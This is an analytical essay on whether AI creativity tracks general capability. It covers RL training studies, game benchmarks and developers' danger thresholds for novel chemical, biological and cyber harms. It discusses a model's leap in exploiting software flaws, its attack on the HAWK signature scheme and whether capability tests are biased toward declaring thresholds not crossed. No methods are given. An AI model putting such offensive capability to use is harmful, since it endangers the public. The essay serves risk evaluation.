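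Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with reward-trained versions, giving each up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models solved more problems when given many. On one mathematics competition, the trained model solved no problem that its base model had missed.

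The formula for repeated tries shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 0.1% chance per try on each of two problems. Training favors one style of solution, so it raises the first chance to 30% but lowers the second to 0.001%. With one try per problem, the trained model is about 150 times as likely to solve at least one. With 1,000 tries per problem, the base model has a 63% chance on each and solves 1.26 problems on average, while the trained model solves 1.01.

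Allowing many tries also rewards guessing. In the American competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of solving any given problem. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming tasks, where guessing is much harder, and read some of the base models' solutions to confirm that the reasoning was valid. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a try as a success only if the answer was correct and an AI judge accepted the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with 1,024 tries.

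Longer training may also give different results. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. It improved most on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that required two operations in a row. The model could then chain more operations than it had practiced. Neither training on single operations nor showing the model worked examples of pairs had this effect. The model learned how to combine operations, which is the same kind of creativity that Dunn saw in the October proof.

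Later work suggests when each side is right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what a model had already been trained on. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when the practice problems were just beyond what it could already do, but did little when they were too easy or too hard. It carried a skill into a new setting only if earlier training had included at least a few examples of that setting.

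The distinction between adding solutions and making them more likely is also less clear when solutions are long. If a model has a 10% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it has a one in ten billion chance of getting them all right. Training that raises the chance per step to 90% raises the overall chance to 35%. Although the solution was possible before training, nobody would have found it by sampling, so for practical purposes the training has created a new ability. The sceptical result is best understood as a finding about short problems and short training. It is still a good warning that training can put some solutions out of reach while making others easier to find.

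### The 1911 test

People had posed each of these problems before an AI solved it. Transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field, often involves a question that nobody has asked yet. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes closer to this kind of creativity. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

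The test is attractive because the examiners know the answer and the model can't have memorized it. But much of the material for general relativity was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model that combined these ideas would have transformed physics by replacing the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. Success would therefore show that a model can make a revolutionary discovery, but not that it has an ability beyond combining existing ideas.

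The result would also depend on the prompt. A prompt that asks for "a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity" already states the problem Einstein was working on, and one that mentions curved space reveals most of the answer. A fair test would require the model to find the problem as well as solve it.

Failure would be hard to interpret because there may be too little old text to train a capable model. For *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, with cut-off years such as 1913. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 450 times as many. A model restricted to text up to 1911 would probably be much less capable in general than today's best models, so its failure would be weak evidence about whether they lack creativity.

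The model would also have had only a weak checker. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. But the astronomer Asaph Hall had already matched the observed orbit in 1894 by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. A generate-and-test search scored on Mercury alone would have accepted Hall's law and stopped.

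## Novel strategy in games and long tasks

In games and long tasks, the problem often changes as someone works on it, because an opponent responds or because each decision alters the options for the next. A novel strategy therefore requires two abilities, finding a new plan and carrying it out without a ruinous mistake, and general capability may not affect them equally.

### Programs that can only play games

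The clearest case of creativity without general capability is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played Go but could not play chess or read a sentence. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would normally have chosen the third or fourth. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human expert had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing there.

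AlphaGo chose its moves by simulating how the game might continue. A neural network first gave each legal move a probability P, based on how experts play. Each simulation then started with the move that had the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that started with that move, n is how many there have been, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Q favors moves that have worked so far, and the rest of the formula favors plausible moves that the search has rarely tried. If every move looks equally good at first, a move with probability P gets its first simulation after about 1/P simulations in total. A one-in-10,000 move therefore has to wait for about 10,000, and AlphaGo could run many more than that in one turn. If the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to a move that people would almost never consider.

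AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against versions of itself. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules and learned entirely by *self-play*. After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favored and the game's result. Moves the network once rated unlikely become likely, so the next search can look further ahead. Old tricks also stop working, because the opponent learns them too.

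The new style spread to human players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to judge their quality. After such programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that did not appear earlier in the record, and the two changes were associated. Some players may simply have copied the programs, so the study is better evidence about how novelty spreads than about where it comes from.

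Strength at a game doesn't guarantee creativity within it. People can solve most of a set of chess puzzles that defeat programs far stronger than they are. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tried to close this gap with a team of AlphaZero players rewarded during training for playing differently from each other. The players came to prefer different openings and pawn structures, and varied more in which side they castled on. The team solved twice as many hard puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. It also solved more of them than a more uniform team, so the extra tries that any team gets can't explain the whole gain. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening gave the team an advantage of about 50 Elo points over ordinary AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 57% against it.

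These systems show that AI can find new strategies without general competence. But they had a perfect simulator and an unambiguous checker, because the rules of a game determine what each move does and who has won. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but nobody can run a company or a negotiation that many times.

### Strategy and the capability index

General models are a better test of whether strategy improves with general capability, but the Epoch Capabilities Index covers strategy poorly. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their domain. The index also only accepts benchmark scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out Elo-style ratings, the usual way to compare competing players.

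Not every test that uses a game measures strategic novelty. The 100 positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* are new, but each has a single best move according to a chess engine, so the task calls for convergent thinking.

### Learning an obscure board game

EBR-bench comes closer. Models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorized it. The player builds a deck of 24 cards and tries to complete up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models play repeatedly and can keep notes, but only the last few playthroughs count, so they have good reason to experiment in the earlier ones.

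Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models did not improve after up to 30 playthroughs. Their problems were partly tactical. The cards left in the deck represent the player's health, time and resources all at once. A mistake makes the player lose cards, a penalty called fatigue, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
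|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also explored too little. Decks fall into 32 broad types, and the best deck can earn perhaps twice as many objectives as the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its exploratory playthroughs, and some never tried another. Newer models did not explore more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the later Claude Opus 4.8.

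To separate finding a plan from carrying it out, Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so a lack of good ideas was not their only problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that part of their difficulty was turning general advice into specific moves.

Within three months, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Earlier models had used the card, but none had worked out how much it could do. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick", according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The ban is reasonable for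 a test of learning, but it removed the benchmark's best example of a model finding a powerful new plan.

The index would not have predicted this discovery. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index when it came out, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. That two-point gap is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. However, one trick in one game is weak evidence, and a slightly less capable model might have found it with more attempts.

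Learning from practice follows general capability more closely. Epoch AI compared models that had ten playthroughs with the same models restricted to two. In the July results, the extra practice made no detectable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI also observed that more capable models take better notes. However, it still saw models repeat the same strategies, and it began testing whether a team of agents would explore more widely.

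### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by leaving out the rules. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a model sees only a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to experiment to learn what the cells represent, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people who were also new to the game.

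Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was extremely fast. The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, a result Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

On the index, Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol only four points below GPT-6 Astra (162 and 166). Even if ARC-AGI-3 measures only general capability, a gap that small could produce a large difference in scores, because scores can rise suddenly on the steep part of the index's S-shaped curve. If ARC Prize tested both models in the same setup, a curve through their scores would climb from 10% to 90% in about six index points. But the same curve predicts at least 98% for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz,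 *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026), so one number per model doesn't fit all three results well. This hints that ability at these games is partly separate from general capability, but three models are too few to measure how separate it is.

### What the two setups measure

All of these scores except the 100% mark for human efficiency come with an important condition, which is what the model is allowed to remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, the software also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

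| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra can evidently work out nearly all of the games, since a better memory can't supply an insight the model never has. But in the standard setup, it often doesn't write down enough to continue from where it left off. Extra reasoning helps a great deal in the standard setup and hardly matters in the adapted one. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it wrote fewer notes when it could think privately, and then lost those thoughts.

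*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup, so it shows much the same gap. Neither figure is the model's "true" ability. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same simple interface. The adapted setup is a better guide to what OpenAI's models can do in practice, because it is closer to how the company intends people to use them.

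Changing a model's procedure can matter even more than changing its memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and plan inside it. On a public set of games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. Some of that gain came from using higher reasoning effort to rerun games that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Even so, the procedure raised the score far more than moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra did on the standard setup. Strategy is therefore causally separable from a model's index score, at least in the sense that developers can improve strategy without changing the model. The same procedure might also raise scores on some of the index's own benchmarks if anyone tried it there.

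Astra also explored efficiently. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a program can solve a game by trying everything and still waste many moves. Instead, models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. When it had tools for running code, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements in one maze game, and another program checked its predictions.

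However, the plans are new only to the model, because people had already solved every game. The games also follow fixed rules and have a definite end, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can find unfamiliar strategies for themselves, but no evidence that they can find ones that would surprise an expert, as move 37 did.

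### Carrying out a plan

A single mistake can make a plan for a long task fail, so small differences in reliability have large effects. In the video game *Slay the Spire*, the player builds a deck of cards and fights a long series of enemies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players.

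Suppose a run at the hardest difficulty contains 50 decisions at which a mistake would be fatal. A player who gets each one right 96.5% of the time would win 17% of runs, and a player who gets each one right 99.7% of the time would win 85%. The models could therefore know nearly as much about strategy as the best players and still lose most of the time. They could also be losing because they make worse plans, and the win rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

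The rapid improvement does suggest that success at long tasks rises with general capability. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were also nearly level on the index, at 168 and 169. But the game is almost ten years old, and models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI therefore tested the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty. That difficulty is easier than the first game's hardest, and the best human players win about 95% of runs at it. The result makes it less likely that models merely repeat other players' strategies, although many ideas from the first game probably still work in the second.

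There is thus stronger evidence linking general capability to carrying out a plan and learning from mistakes than to finding a new plan. Newer models took better notes and won longer games, but they did not try more kinds of deck. AlphaGo found new plans without any general capability. However, Astra's trick with the card suggests that finding new plans is also linked to general capability, since weaker models had the same card and missed the trick.

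### Negotiation, business and live opponents

An older result from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private alliances and can break their promises, suggests that even negotiation can be separated from general capability. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta's FAIR Diplomacy Team, 2022) describes Cicero, a system that played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2022. A separate planning program chose the moves and decided what the language model should negotiate for.

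Simulated businesses test reliability more than invention. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a vending machine for months of simulated time, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then rarely recovered. The difficulty was in continuing to stock popular drinks at a sensible price, which requires no new ideas. These models are long out of date, so their failures don't show how often current models would fail.

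There is little evidence on how well AI systems play against adaptive opponents. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, note that models that take images as well as text often struggle to coordinate with allies and adapt to opponents whose position they can only partly see. They also criticize existing tests based on real-time strategy games for using fixed scenarios and failing to separate different strategic demands. Allen and McDonald (2026) likewise found existing benchmarks inadequate for business strategy and used simulations instead. Reliably measuring how performance against adaptive opponents correlates with a capability index would require many models to play the same opponents under the same conditions.

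It would also require a way to recognize a new strategy. Shin and colleagues could do this for Go because they had seventy years of recorded professional moves. Negotiations and businesses have no comparable record, and a profit or win rate doesn't show whether the strategy was new.

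## Danger thresholds that depend on novelty

Several developers' safety policies set one danger threshold for helping people cause harm in known ways and a higher one for helping them find new ways to cause it.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

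On May 26, 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2, its capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing these weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model would no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

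Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification and expected its past arguments that models fell short of CB-2 to remain valid. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public list of policy versions that the update "revises our threshold" to better track the threat. A model that made an expert team several times faster without replacing anyone might meet the old description but not the new one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that scenario.

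OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it helps novices create known threats. It has "Critical" capability if it can help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole process without people. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a single level for biological and chemical weapons, based on how much severe harm a model's help could add, with no separate level for novel threats.

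| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop novel ones |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or works without people |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks | Attacks many well-defended systems without people, or devises novel strategies against them |
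| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Adds severe expected harm, by known or new means | None |

Both thresholds may depend on the same general capability, with developing something novel requiring more of it, as a harder exam does. Anthropic has applied stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons since May 2025, and eighteen months later it still judged that its best public model fell short of CB-2. Models became far more capable in that time, so their ability to develop something novel may be lagging behind their general capability. But the same delay would occur if the two thresholds were far apart on a single scale.

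### The evidence for "not crossed"

The latest judgment concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

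Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes much of the evidence from the *system card* for Mythos 5.2, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. Teams that included experts used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report produced with this model or an earlier one had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

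The estimate of working days, which shows how much labor the model saves, rose by a factor of 1.8. The feasibility score, which shows whether the resulting plan would be likely to work, stayed low. The system card also reports that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A model with that weakness could save a specialist a lot of time without being able to replace one, so Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable under the current wording.

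However, the evidence is thin, because there were few participants and they had to guess how they would have done without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

Researchers can test the lower threshold more directly, by comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't. Hong and colleagues did this with 153 people in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026) and found that the models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A similar trial for CB-2 would need many world-leading specialists, and few exist. It would also have no answer key, and nobody can responsibly build a novel weapon to find out whether a plan works. Graders would therefore have to judge plans on paper. Experts who judged AI research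 ideas this way overrated them in the trial where 43 researchers later carried ideas out.

Anthropic has also become less sure of its negative judgments. In June 2026 it called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those on earlier models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR pointed out that it depended on tests that need a lot of human labor. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

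### The jump in hacking ability

Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for testing whether a dangerous ability can advance faster than general capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at *exploiting* software flaws, or turning them into working attacks. The review found the practical gain in *finding* flaws unclear.

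General capability had jumped as well. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken six or seven months.

A gain of six or seven months' progress is not the same as a lead of that size, because two months really had passed. Anthropic reported that its models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, so

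general lead = 5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

The model was therefore about five months ahead in general capability and seven months ahead at exploiting flaws. The general lead accounts for most of the lead at exploiting flaws, and the remaining two months or so is too small a difference to interpret. Anthropic fitted its line to only eight models, and Claude Opus 4.7, which it considered on trend, was a point above the line, or nearly a month ahead. Epoch AI's estimate is also uncertain and may not refer to the same group of models.

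There is also some risk of circularity. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, and outsiders can't tell how many of them reward the coding skills that hacking requires. If many do, the index would rise with hacking ability even if other abilities did not improve.

A five-month lead can still look like a sudden leap to people who use the model. As with long proofs and games, a modest gain in reliability at each step of an attack greatly raises the chance of completing the whole attack, so the leap doesn't have to involve any special talent for hacking.

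The contrast between exploiting flaws and finding them is better evidence that abilities can separate. Someone exploiting a known flaw can run an attack and see at once whether it works. Finding a flaw also allows guesses to be tested, but it requires choosing where to search in a large program that may contain no flaws worth finding. Models may have improved less at choosing where to search, although the evidence on finding flaws was unclear rather than negative.

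Results from later models fit the view that exploit skill mostly follows general capability. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview but far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to a less powerful line of models.

### New weaknesses in cryptography

The same model soon made a discovery that was new to experts. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had yet deployed it. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

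The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which makes the key far more than twice as easy to break. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of breaking the key. A 128-bit key strength means about 2^128 steps to break the key, while 64 bits means about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

The attack on the signature scheme meets the standard definition of creativity, since it was new and cryptographers acted on it immediately. It is also much clearer evidence than any report scored for feasibility. Mathematicians can check such an attack without harming anyone, so a new attack is far easier to confirm than a new weapon.

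Tests before release can miss a model's ability to make a new and harmful discovery if nobody has yet paid for a large enough search. Anthropic published the attack more than three months after it announced Mythos Preview. The expert teams in the biology tests had 16 hours, and a 60-hour search with a large budget may find things that a shorter one misses.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and gives no methods. The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan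 to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use and that Britain's cyber agency considers it new and valid.

Two companies made these discoveries at about the same time, which suggests that the ability comes with general capability rather than from a peculiarity of one model. But HAWK had shown in July that cryptography was worth trying, so both companies may have put extra effort into it. Until they publish their methods, outsiders can't tell whether the models combined known techniques or found something more original.

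Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has no novelty threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report leaves them out of its core threats, and the case for including them has become stronger since.

### How much faster AI makes AI research

Automated AI research is the third field in which developers set danger thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is about speed and does not mention novelty. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which summarizes the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason for the increase. If research needs new ideas that models can't supply, progress should slow long before reaching that rate.

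METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

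Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress has two sources:

growth in capability = growth from better methods + growth from more training compute

Suppose compute and better methods each originally contributed one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. If better methods originally contributed two units and compute one, better methods have to contribute five to double the total from three to six, an increase by a factor of 2.5. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

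Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of work, so two to three times as much progress requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

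A speed-up of ten would limit how much of a bottleneck creativity can be. If AI gives no help with a share u of researchers' work, then

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ u

Suppose choosing which ideas to try took a fifth of researchers' time before AI. If AI didn't help with that choice, researchers could work at most five times as fast, even if everything else became instant. A tenfold speed-up would therefore mean that AI helps with the choice, that the choice never took much time, or that quick experiments have made choosing well less important. But the figure of ten comes from a simple model and an uncertain estimate, and the staff's reports are informal, so this is only a reason to doubt that taste is severely limiting research.

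### Which research tasks lag

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports how much performance varied between tasks.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

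In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) added more open-ended tasks to its regular tests. Newsroom America reported the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

| Task | Quick to check? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Mostly | 79% completed |
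| Making a training program run faster | Yes | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |
| Writing code that serves models to users | Mostly | 25% completed |
| Designing new tests of AI models | No | METR's staff judged none useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | Worse than people |

The agents did badly on both tasks that had no quick check, as one would expect if judgment lags behind general capability. But designing a useful test also requires a new idea, so the failure could be one of invention, judgment or both. The agents also failed three quarters of the tasks that involved code for serving models, where a program either runs well or doesn't. Ordinary engineering difficulty is therefore part of what holds back automated research.

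Research skill can rise with little change in Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz reports from the company's August Risk Report that "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally, was 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic specialized the model for internal work. If so, a developer can raise research ability partly independently of general capability, although it's unclear from the score whether the model had better ideas or just did more of the work.

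### Do the tests lean toward "not crossed"?

Critics argue that a company that waits for proof before declaring a threshold crossed will usually declare it too late. A summary on gentic.news describes the gap between the thresholds' wording and what the tests measure as a structural bias toward "not crossed".

The bias is largest when a test often misses the ability it is looking for. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a model can help develop a novel weapon. If the test detects 90% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a negative result lowers the chance to about 3%. If it detects only 40%, a negative result lowers it only to

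(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

Developers can't tell which case they are in. To measure how often a test detects the ability, they would need models known to have it, and so far no developer has confirmed one. This is less of a problem for tests for known weapons, because experts know what a correct answer looks like.

Some of the disputes over automated research support the critics. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.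 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it, and Mowshowitz objects that the company still didn't say so when it released Mythos 5.2. An estimate ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether the factor has reached two, but Anthropic treated the uncertainty as a reason to say "not yet".

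Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. In its announcement of the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available before longer studies ended.

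Anthropic adds safeguards before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold, which limits the damage if it wrongly judges that the model has not. It introduced safeguards for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower one. It also launched Fable 5, the public version, with almost all biology queries blocked.

This is a good reply for models that the public uses, but it is less convincing for automated research, where the models work inside the company and a filter on public queries makes no difference. Precaution by one company also does little to persuade others. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty makes its case weak when it asks governments and competitors to act.

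The critics instead propose adding intermediate warning levels, so that developers act cautiously before anyone can demonstrate the full ability. For novel weapons, such a level might be a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 in the expert-team tests. Developers could measure that now, though Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden change in advance. Developers would also have to keep a warning level fixed once results approached it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and automated research since the previous report.

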